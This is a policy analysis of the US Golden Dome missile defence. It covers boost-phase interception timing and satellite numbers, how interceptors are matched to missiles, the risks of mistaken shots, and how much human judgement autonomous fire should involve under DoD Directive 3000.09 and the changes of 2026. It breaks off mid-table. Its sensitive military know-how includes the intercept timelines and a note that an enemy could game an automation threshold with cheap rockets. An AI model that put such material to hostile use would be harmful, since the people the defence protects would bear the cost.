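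Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska, some Patriot and other Army batteries, and extra protection for Washington and the nuclear command. The Alaskan interceptors aim at warheads in midcourse, when they coast through space after the missile's engines have stopped. For a missile from North Korea, this phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised 2025). An officer can normally judge an attack in that time, so the claim that nobody has time to decide applies mainly to the interceptors in orbit.

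Guetlein said in September that the programme had opened its first operational site, according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. He also said that the command-and-control system, which would link sensors, computers and weapons across the country, had been tested successfully in December and again in the summer. In November his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said the system had "passed with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details of the tests are hard to find. Without those details, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the tests included a friendly rocket or a false alarm. Guetlein says he keeps the design secret to avoid helping an enemy.

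The orbital interceptors are at an earlier stage. The Space Force has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, and plans to demonstrate a first capability in 2028, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. The companies compete for prizes at four milestones, and Guetlein announced in August that all 12 had passed the first. Flight tests begin in 2027. According to a later Bloomberg report, relayed in The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to write the interceptors' control software because their first results were too weak.

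Congress may never pay for the full network. Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on spending, estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for everything in Trump's order. The Insider reports that the orbital interceptors alone could cost more than $700 billion by the CBO's estimate, and that Guetlein would abandon them if they cost too much. Senators have asked for an independent estimate, and the Democrats, who have doubts about the project, take control of Congress in January 2027.

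### How long an interceptor in orbit has

The boost phase is the first few minutes of a ballistic missile's flight, while its engines burn. The bright exhaust makes the missile easy to see, and it has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. An interceptor has to reach the missile before the engines have given the warheads enough speed to hit the defended country.

The American Physical Society, the main organisation of American physicists, analysed the timing in a 2003 study. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) give its main results in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*. They modelled liquid-fuel intercontinental missiles and solid-fuel ones, which burn faster.

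1. Satellites watch for a hot exhaust. Clouds may hide the missile until it reaches about 7 kilometres.
2. A jet aircraft or a large fire can also make a bright spot, so the computer waits until the spot moves sideways at high speed.
3. The computer follows it long enough to estimate its general direction.
4. The interceptor fires, flies towards a predicted meeting point and releases a small vehicle that steers into the missile.

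| Seconds after the missile's launch | Liquid fuel | Solid fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest time to fire, with no time for a decision | 65 | 45 |
| Last safe moment to hit the missile | 235 | 165 |
| Engines stop | 240 | 170 |
| Time for the interceptor's flight if it fires at once | 170 | 120 |
| Time for its flight after a 30-second assessment | 140 | 90 |

The fourth row shows why the study found that the defence "could fire only once", as quoted in Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense*. The defenders could fire two interceptors together, but if they waited to see whether the first had missed, a second would arrive too late.

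In the last step, the interceptor and the missile approach each other at 10 kilometres a second or more, and the interceptor has to respond to any change in the missile's path within a tenth of a second. That is too fast for a person, so any human decision has to come before the interceptor fires.

On a ship, the horizon limits the time for that decision, but in orbit the limit depends largely on how many interceptors the country buys. Satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so at any moment most of them are out of range of a particular launch site. If the interceptors are close together, one will always be near the missile and can fire later, but if they are far apart, the nearest may need the full 120 seconds to reach it.

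Kleppner and colleagues calculated that about 1,600 satellites would be needed to keep one or two interceptors within reach of a single solid-fuelled missile from North Korea or Iran. That figure allows no time for a decision. The table below extends it with a rough calculation based on the study's interceptor, which accelerates at 10 g to 4 kilometres a second. The calculation assumes that the number of satellites needed is inversely proportional to the area each one can cover, and it ignores gravity and the curve of the Earth.

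| Time for a decision | Interceptor's flight | Distance it can cover | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 s | 400 km | 1,600 |
| 10 s | 110 s | 360 km | 2,000 |
| 30 s | 90 s | 280 km | 3,300 |
| 60 s | 60 s | 160 km | 10,000 |

Giving a person 30 seconds to decide would roughly double the size of the network. A government that builds the smaller network saves a great deal of money, so it can't claim that physics is the only reason it left no time for a human decision. Against the slower liquid-fuelled missile, the same method gives about 700 satellites with no decision time and 1,100 with 30 seconds.

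These figures are all generous to the defence, because the study assumed that the attacker had only the missile technology of the early 1960s and left out countermeasures and command problems. If an attacker built a missile that burned for 130 seconds instead of 170, the rough calculation suggests that the defence would need about 4,500 satellites, even if it allowed no time for a decision. A faster-burning missile could therefore cancel everything the defenders had gained by automating. According to APS News' *APS Study Questions Feasibility of Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003), the study concluded that boost-phase defence would not be viable against solid-fuelled missiles. In 2012, a National Academies committee advised the Pentagon to stop investing in boost-phase systems.

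Supporters reply that the technology has changed. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* cites much cheaper launches and better sensors, computers and manufacturing. Cheaper launches do make a network of thousands of interceptors more realistic and lower the cost of allowing more time for a decision, but they don't change how long the missile burns.

### Which interceptor takes which missile

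When more than one missile is in the air, a person or a computer has to match interceptors to targets. Suppose missiles A and B are climbing and two interceptors are in range. The first can reach either missile, but the second can reach only A. If the computer sends the first interceptor to A because A is closer, B escapes. If it sends the first to B and the second to A, both missiles have an interceptor on the way.

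Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Ten interceptors and ten missiles allow more than 3.6 million one-to-one pairings, far too many for a person to compare. A computer can find the best one quickly without trying them all. The problem is harder when several interceptors can target the same missile, but a computer can usually find a good answer in time.

A computer still needs to know what counts as a good answer. If each interceptor succeeds with probability P, and n of them go after one missile, a common measure of the expected damage is

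expected damage = sum over all missiles of [value of stopping the missile × (1 − P)^n]

The computer looks for the assignment that minimises this total, but people have to supply the values. Suppose there are two missiles and two interceptors, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success. If both missiles matter equally, the best plan is to fire one interceptor at each. If planners give one missile more than five times the value of the other, perhaps because it carries more warheads, the best plan is to fire both interceptors at it and let the other through. A programmer could make that choice years earlier by typing in a number, so a responsible official should approve the number.

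In the boost phase, the computer could not determine which city a missile was heading for. Paths from one launch site in North Korea or Iran to the 48 contiguous American states spread across about 40 degrees, and a missile can turn during its climb. The values would therefore have to depend on the type of missile and where it was launched.

*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack with hundreds of launches, many of them within reach of several interceptors. A computer would have to choose between those interceptors, decide which missiles to leave for later defences, and work out which apparent launches were really decoys or debris. The paper concludes that there would be "no time for a human decision on each shot". That is right for an attack of this size, since even one second per missile would take several minutes.

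A network that could send several interceptors at each of hundreds of missiles would have to be enormous, though. Kleppner and colleagues' 1,600 satellites would usually have two interceptors in position. If ten missiles were launched together from the same area, eight would meet no interceptor, and a network that could meet all ten would need about 16,000 satellites. *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that outside analysts and members of Congress have raised the same worry about the cost of stopping more than one or two missiles at once.

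An officer could also make one decision about the whole attack, such as permitting the system to engage every missile rising from a particular region, and let the computer match interceptors to missiles. On the rough figures above, allowing 30 seconds for that decision would double the size of the network needed, regardless of how many missiles were launched. A person would then decide whether an attack is happening, which is where human judgement matters most, but a country that can barely afford the smaller network is unlikely to buy one twice the size.

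### Who decides that the threat has accelerated

Guetlein told a conference on 14 September 2026 that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, as Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him. He said it could rely increasingly on machines as a threat accelerated.

Others connected with the programme differ on how much control people should have. Holmes said early in 2026 that AI would quickly present options to decision-makers, which leaves the choice with a person. Defense One (2025) quotes a contractor named Wald, who wanted to move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut fire-control staff from a dozen people to two. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds, La Nación reports. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argued in August 2025 that Golden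 Dome's command and control must work without human input, according to Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*.

Guetlein's version could include all of these at different moments, which makes it attractive. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome and work in the defence industry, accept that no chain of command could act on thousands of tracks during a hypersonic attack. But they compare his description to a slider that nobody has been told to move. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the machine then accepts or rejects. They also ask what happens if an enemy learns what moves the slider. An enemy who knew that a certain number of launches turned on automatic fire could launch that many cheap rockets to make the defence waste interceptors, or stay just below that number.

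Guetlein wants the first stage to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders, but such an attack would come in peacetime, when the system would be entirely under human control. The leaders who would have to approve more automation would also be the attack's targets. The Soviet Union's Perimeter had a similar weakness, because leaders had to switch it on before an attack killed them. The midcourse interceptors planned for 2028 may leave enough time for a deputy to take over, but the orbital ones would not, so somebody would have to delegate the authority beforehand or leave them on automatic all the time.

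Gopalaswamy and Dant give two cases in which American forces struggled to decide how to respond to drones. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Personnel at the base detected the drones but could not establish their purpose, and nobody there had the authority to act. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American post in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and the defenders did not fire an interceptor.

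At Langley, the Air Force had more than two weeks to decide who was in charge, so speed was not the main problem, and a faster computer would not have settled that question. Tower 22 is closer to the problem in orbit, because the defenders had to tell a friendly object from a hostile one. It was also the reverse of the Gettysburg case, in which the ship's crew fired at friendly jets returning to their carrier. A rule that protected anything arriving when a friendly drone was due would have let the attacker through at Tower 22, while a rule that fired at anything unidentified might have destroyed the friendly drone.

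Gopalaswamy and Dant see a better model in Israel's Home Front Command, the military body that warns civilians of attacks. When a radar detects a launch, computers can send a warning within seconds without anyone approving it. People wrote the rules beforehand and have tested them against thousands of real launches. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the rules for interceptors in orbit to be written and tested with the same discipline.

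The comparison is useful but too favourable to orbital defence. A false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, and the army can adjust the rule if it happens too often, whereas a false shot destroys somebody's rocket. An orbital defence would also have very little practice to learn from, because the United States does not face thousands of intercontinental missile launches. Its operators would rely on simulations, and in 2003 Patriot's trainers could not reproduce the false tracks that the system's own radars were creating.

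Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contracts awarded so far and found none for the rule that connects a sensor to a weapon, for a model to rehearse that rule, or for a test to show that it works. They want this work done before the first interceptor enters service, and say that none of it requires new hardware. They propose that the government specify the decision software as a separate part with open interfaces, so that no single supplier controls it, and that a neutral company connect it to the other companies' equipment.

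The contest from which the Pentagon excluded SpaceX suggests that the government is buying some of the software. But having software that can control interceptors doesn't determine when they may fire or who may authorise them to. A neutral company can't decide that either, and companies in the authors' own industry would presumably compete for the job. The President, Congress or a named commander needs to answer the authors' questions about authority.

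### The argument over Reagan's defence

Congress argued about the same question in the 1980s. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, would also have put weapons in orbit to destroy Soviet missiles during their boost phase. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1984, officials discussed a response so fast that computers might have to begin it without the President. When Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the decision-making process, George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that he certainly hadn't.

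In 1987 Congress used the annual defence law to bar federal agencies from developing command systems for boost-phase defences that could open fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". This ruled out a system that switched itself on. It did not clearly require a decision on each shot, because it did not specify how early the decision had to come or how many shots it could cover. An officer who turned on automatic fire for the next hour could claim to have made an affirmative decision.

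Guetlein's slider could pass that test if a person with the right rank moved it, but would fail if the computer moved it in response to the number of launches. Congress has rewritten much of missile-defence law since then, so the old limit may no longer apply. Nobody had to test the limit's meaning in the 1980s because the orbital weapons never entered service. The CBO's director of national security analysis told senators in September 2026 that Trump's order is closer to Reagan's plan than to recent policy, which focused on defending against a few missiles from a country like North Korea (reported in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*). If Congress wants a limit this time, it could specify who may turn on automatic fire, for how long and against launches from which countries.

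### The cost of a mistaken shot

A satellite launcher and a long-range missile look much alike at first. Both rise on a bright exhaust, tilt over and gain speed. Kleppner and colleagues say that a rocket that seems threatening could turn out to be a peaceful space launch. The computer would have to decide whether to fire after 45 to 65 seconds, when it has only a rough estimate of where the rocket is going.

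China and Russia together launch around 100 rockets into orbit a year. If a computer on permanent automatic fire mistook one in 1,000 of them for an attack, it would shoot at an innocent rocket about once every ten years. If people switched on automatic fire for only ten days a year, this would happen less than once every 300 years on average. That makes Guetlein's plan to keep people in control during peacetime sensible. Its weakness is that the remaining mistakes would all happen during a crisis, when the other side would be most likely to mistake the shot for an attack.

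A rule could exempt from interception any launch from a known space centre or any launch that a country has announced beforehand. As with civil airways in the Persian Gulf, an enemy could then disguise an attack as an exempt launch. But a nuclear attack from a space centre would need large missiles there, which satellites could look for in the weeks before, so this gap may be easier to guard than an airway.

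Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sees little risk in an automatic response, and he has a strong case if the object is a missile. The American Physical Society estimates that one nuclear warhead over a major city could kill a million people, while an interceptor that hits an empty rocket may kill nobody. On this view, firing at a harmless object is a smaller mistake than failing to fire at a missile, so the defenders should fire when in doubt.

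Some rockets carry astronauts, though, so even the direct harm from a mistaken shot is not always small. The location of the intercept also matters, because even at the last safe moment, a missile in its boost phase is within about 500 kilometres of its launch site. An American interceptor would often hit it above or near the country that launched it, and that country might have been testing a missile or launching a satellite.

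Whether to fire can depend on whose rocket it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer is 50 per cent sure a rocket is a missile aimed at a city of a million people, and that the interceptor works half the time. Firing would save 250,000 lives on average. If the rocket is North Korean and shooting at it by mistake would lead only to angry statements, firing is clearly the better choice. If it is Russian, and shooting at it by mistake has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, firing would also cause 500,000 deaths on average. That is twice the number of lives it would save, so it is better to hold fire.

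Russia would also be unlikely to attack with a single missile, so firing at a lone Russian rocket should require much more evidence than firing at one from North Korea during a war. Detecting hundreds of rockets at once is stronger evidence of an attack, because so many separate mistakes are improbable. That reasoning fails if one faulty sensor or a cyberattack creates all the false tracks, as interference apparently did for several Patriot batteries in 2003. Automatic fire against a large attack would be much safer if two independent kinds of sensor had to detect it first.

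If the defence holds fire in the boost phase, midcourse interceptors can still stop the missile before it reaches a city, and people have many more minutes to examine the track. How much this reduces the risk depends on how well those interceptors work. The American Physical Society judges that current American defences have little ability to stop intercontinental missiles and will probably remain weak for the next 15 years. Decoys make midcourse interception harder, which is a good reason to want an early shot. If the later defences improved, a cautious rule in the boost phase would carry less risk.

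Even a correct shot can have a terrible result, because an interceptor that hits the rocket will probably not destroy the warheads, which continue on a shorter path. Kleppner and colleagues give the example of a North Korean missile aimed at Alaska. To protect Alaska, the defence would have to hit it within 227 seconds of launch, but the warheads might then fall on Russia. There would be no time for a person to weigh this during the attack, so the defence would need a rule, in which Russia would have a strong interest, for whether to take such a shot or leave the missile to the Alaskan interceptors.

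Golden Dome could also affect a nuclear rival without firing. The American Physical Society notes that a defence protects decisively only when it is almost perfect, but rivals respond to it at once, often by building more weapons. Russia has repeatedly said that Golden Dome undermines strategic stability (AiF's *Bloomberg*). The Atlantic Council sees a benefit in an imperfect defence, because it would leave an attacker unsure of success and help protect the American forces needed to retaliate.

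Automation adds a risk to this older dispute. A defence that could never stop a full Russian attack might still stop a few missiles that survived an American first strike. If Russian commanders learned during a crisis that the orbital interceptors had moved to automatic fire, they might read it as preparation for such a strike, even if Guetlein's successor had only wanted to be ready for a Russian one. Keeping the change secret would avoid that reaction, but if an interceptor then hit a Russian rocket carrying a satellite by mistake, Moscow could not tell that a computer had applied the wrong rule. The United States could reduce the danger by telling rivals beforehand which announced launches its interceptors will not fire on. It could also set up a direct line for reporting a mistaken shot, which would cost very little.

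## United States policy: Directive 3000.09 and the changes of 2026

Whether the Pentagon may let interceptors in orbit fire automatically depends partly on Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. Under the 2023 version, people exercise judgement when they design, approve and deploy a weapon, but they need not approve each shot. That version also exempts many missile defences from the highest level of approval.

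### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator watches and can override is still autonomous, but the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still track them, time the shot and steer itself.

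A specific group has to be a particular set of objects, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of aircraft. An officer who sees eight missiles coming from one hostile launcher and orders the ship to stop them has probably selected a specific group, so the engagement is semi-autonomous even though nobody has judged each missile individually. A captain who activates an Aegis doctrine statement in Auto-Special has approved a set of conditions without selecting any target, so Aegis is then a supervised autonomous weapon.

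A weapon with both autonomous and non-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for approval purposes. A new gun like Phalanx would therefore need senior approval or an exemption, even if its crews always left it in manual mode.

### Where human judgement comes in

The directive's main rule is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The glossary defines 17 terms, but not this phrase.

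The detailed requirements give some idea of what it means. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. Under this rule, the Patriot interceptor that homed in on an F/A-18 in 2003 should probably have destroyed itself when it found no ballistic missile.

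| Stage | Who is responsible | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The service or agency developing the weapon | Build in usable controls, safety features and limits on time and area |
| Approval | Senior officials, or the usual acquisition authorities if the weapon is exempt | Decide whether to develop it, then whether to field it |
| Deployment | Regional and other senior commanders | Use it only in the ways for which it was designed, tested and approved |
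| Activation | Whoever authorises or operates it | Take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| Each shot | Nobody in particular, if the weapon is autonomous | No separate approval required |

Horowitz describes appropriate judgement as an informed human decision before the use of force. In one of his examples, a pilot launches a missile that uses AI to find its own target in an area where communications don't work. Nobody can stop the missile after launch, but Horowitz considers it enough that a commander authorised the use of force and a person fired the missile. In another, an uncrewed aircraft is sent to attack enemy bombers, and the commander who sent it answers for what it does. He expects an autonomous tank to need much closer oversight, because it would meet a greater variety of situations and targets. As a rule of thumb, he finds autonomy easier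 to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. By that measure, the case for automatic fire is much stronger for a ship alone in the Pacific than for one under the airways of the Persian Gulf.

### Testing and senior review

The testing requirements cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Testers must examine the hardware and software, try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and look for unexpected behaviour. Changes made after the first operational tests require further testing to show that the safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's operating environment that call for more tests.

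All this is meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never firing. That is reasonable, since a defence that never fires can get its own crew killed. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, whereas the engineers behind the Navy's ship defences did set a ratio between false automatic launches and false recommendations.

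An autonomous weapon without an exemption also needs senior approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve it. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. In the first review, officials check whether the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. By the second, the service must have demonstrated that the weapon works, as do the training and procedures for using it. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

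At the second review, officials must verify that the makers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. In 2003, the Army could not repair Patriot's software in the ten days between the system's two fatal accidents. A new Patriot, however, would probably be exempt from this review.

### The exemption for missile defence

The exemption covers an autonomous weapon that meets all of these conditions:

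- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- It selects materiel (equipment) as targets, and not people.
- It provides local defence for a base with people on it, or for a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.
- It intercepts a time-critical attack or a saturation attack.

The weapon can be some distance from the base or ship and protect it through a network. Horowitz says such defences are exempt because they have existed for decades and the ordinary checks are enough for them.

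Targeted equipment can have people inside it. Horowitz counts Phalanx as exempt, and Phalanx can fire at crewed aircraft and boats, so the exemption is wider than ARI's, which covers only defences against projectiles. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it doesn't require the attack to be fast or large. A gun guarding an empty boat could be exempt even if its operator had several minutes to decide.

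The directive does not define "local", "time-critical" or "saturation", so officials have to interpret them for each weapon. In the table below, the answer for Phalanx comes from Horowitz, and the others are inferences from the directive's text.

| Weapon | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a warship | Yes | It defends a crewed ship, and the operator has an override |
| Patriot at an air base | Probably | It defends people on a base, and the crew can abort an interceptor in flight |
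| Trophy on a tank | Probably | It defends a crew, though they can prevent only the next engagement and not the current one |
| Automatic interceptors in orbit | Doubtful | They would defend a whole country, which is hard to call local |

The Pentagon could argue that an orbital interceptor is exempt when the missile is heading for a military base. But the computer can't calculate a missile's target during the boost phase, so the exemption would be hard to apply. If the interceptors are not exempt, officials would have to approve them before formal development. Research and prototypes don't need this approval, as Horowitz points out, so the first review may not be due yet.

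An exemption removes only the senior review. The design rules, the tests, the legal review and the duty to train operators remain. Officials must record why the weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify the weapon for other purposes without senior approval. If a commander set a gun meant for defending a base to sink any boat entering a harbour, the exemption would no longer apply.

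### Doctrine and orders in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which describes how American forces choose what to fire at. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

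The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It describes what may become necessary and does not authorise the use of any particular weapon. The idea is also old in missile defence, where Aegis and Phalanx crews have monitored automatic firing since the 1980s. Choosing targets for planned attacks in the same way would be a larger change, since there is often time for a person to decide.

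A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements could be true if the official meant the outer loop and did not count Phalanx's fixed rules as AI. Another official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. The phrase does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz says his office left it out on purpose.

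On 5 June Trump signed the memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House wants the update to respect the chain of command and to fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it as needed. Under that definition, a crew that turned off a faulty gun after one wrong shot had hit someone would still have controlled it.

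The 90 days ended on 3 September. Web and news searches found no updated directive and no reliable report of one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text that it has not made public, so the 2023 version is the latest whose contents are known.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rushed update could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He was also concerned about American bases abroad. If an autonomous weapon killed people in an allied country, that country might expel American forces or close its airspace to them, which would give an enemy a reason to trick the weapon into firing. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk and whether it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following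 week.

Anthropic, an American company whose models the Pentagon uses on its classified networks, had already tried to set limits by contract. In January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, arguing that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercive actions. NSPM-11 later directed officials to ensure that no company could disable or restrict AI that troops depend on. Anthropic's terms would have covered only its own models even if it had prevailed.

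### New offices and faster approvals

At the start of July, Williams (2026, *Under new management*) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. This put more of the Pentagon's drone programmes under one official. That official could influence how quickly the systems reach the field, although managing programmes is a different job from deciding how much autonomy a weapon may have.

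On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main provisions. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review for the same weapon and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. Some of these details may have changed, because Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

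Many automatic counter-drone guns would be exempt from senior review, which makes the legal and safety reviews the main checks on them. Ten days may be enough to review a simple jammer, but not a gun that selects its own targets near an airport. The memo also leaves the rules on using the weapons unchanged. Faster approval of equipment would not have given anyone at Langley air base authority to act against the drones in 2023.

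Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them to the whole military. The United States has 11 combatant commands and rarely adds one. The last was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo dated 30 November that sets a timetable for the command. The Pentagon would choose a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin limited operations by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but if Congress does not pass it, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has. The milestones cover staffing, careers and purchasing powers, but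 not rules for automatic fire. The command's mission is to build drones and other unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, so it may have little to do with Patriot or Aegis.

### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to put much of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. According to Liang, autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The bill would make the existing review process legally binding and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology.

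Requiring a way to intervene would make little difference to Trophy, because its crew has no time to use one. The ability to turn the system off beforehand might satisfy the requirement.

Two other provisions of the bill could do more for missile defence. One would set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With a shared record like this in 2003, the Patriot units in Kuwait might have known about the false tracks in Jordan. The other would require targeting records to be kept, which would help investigators reconstruct an accident.

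The House committee's version sets fewer specific rules and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require an updated directive that takes many of the same issues into account. In the summer it was still unclear whether Congress would pass the Senate's clauses, and it may have changed or dropped them since. The bill would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

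### An undefined standard and a private review

Liang writes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, and NOTUS makes the same complaint about the Senate bill. A flexible standard is useful because no single amount of supervision would suit both a tank's grenade defence and a network of interceptors in orbit. But the flexibility also makes it hard to prove that a weapon has too little supervision. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase American officials have consistently rejected. Horowitz objects to it for the same reason he objects to the loop terms.

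Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and objects to the secrecy of the reviews. It quotes a 2019 report for Congress, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review in the policy's first seven years. Every weapon may have fitted an exemption, or some reviews may have been secret. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, the Pentagon said it could not comment on any particular weapon. The directive requires officials to record why a weapon is exempt but not to publish the reason, so outsiders cannot check how broadly officials interpret words such as "local".

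The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and no separate test for urgency. A waiver may be justified if soldiers are dying from a new kind of attack, but a service is also most likely to have skipped tests in such an emergency. An expiry date would force the Pentagon to complete the review once the emergency had passed.

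Defenders of the directive reply that it was never meant to do what critics expect of it. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version, Horowitz said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense welcomed the directive's flowchart and new advisory group, which turned a vague process into one that officials could follow. Horowitz sees the senior review as a simple checklist that any sound weapon should pass. He thinks the real harm comes from officers who don't propose autonomous weapons because they wrongly believe such weapons are forbidden.

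This is a reply to the charge that the directive is a barrier, but it also supports much of what the critics say. If the checklist contains only requirements that every weapon must already meet, the review adds senior officials' attention but no higher standard. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the 2026 update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He also thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

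The definitions also cause a problem when separate software makes the important choices. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. In Golden Dome, for example, one company may build the interceptors and another the program that tells them when to fire. A review of only the interceptors would miss the rule that decides which rockets they destroy.

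## A proposed five-second minimum for attacks on people and vehicles

Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but doesn't specify how long a person needs to exercise it. In 2026 Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), proposed that American law should guarantee at least five seconds. The argument that people are too slow to decide suits missile defence, but she wants to stop it from being used to justify attacks on soldiers, vehicles and boats. Those targets move far more slowly than missiles, so if people have no time to judge them, the target's speed usually isn't the cause.

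### What the rule would require

Viteznik imagines a naval intelligence officer whose targeting system reports with 94 per cent confidence that an enemy attack boat is closing on American ships. The officer has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio signal it is partly based on came from the boat in the satellite image. She approves the attack, and the system records her approval as a human decision.

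The proposal would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and "platforms", such as vehicles and ships. It would exclude weapons that intercept incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it when an operation required. A longer paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), adds that commanders who waive the rule would have to notify Congress, much as the government does for covert action.

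The cost of waiting depends on how fast the target moves. The speeds below are round numbers.

| Target | Speed | Distance covered in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.5 m/s | 7.5 m |
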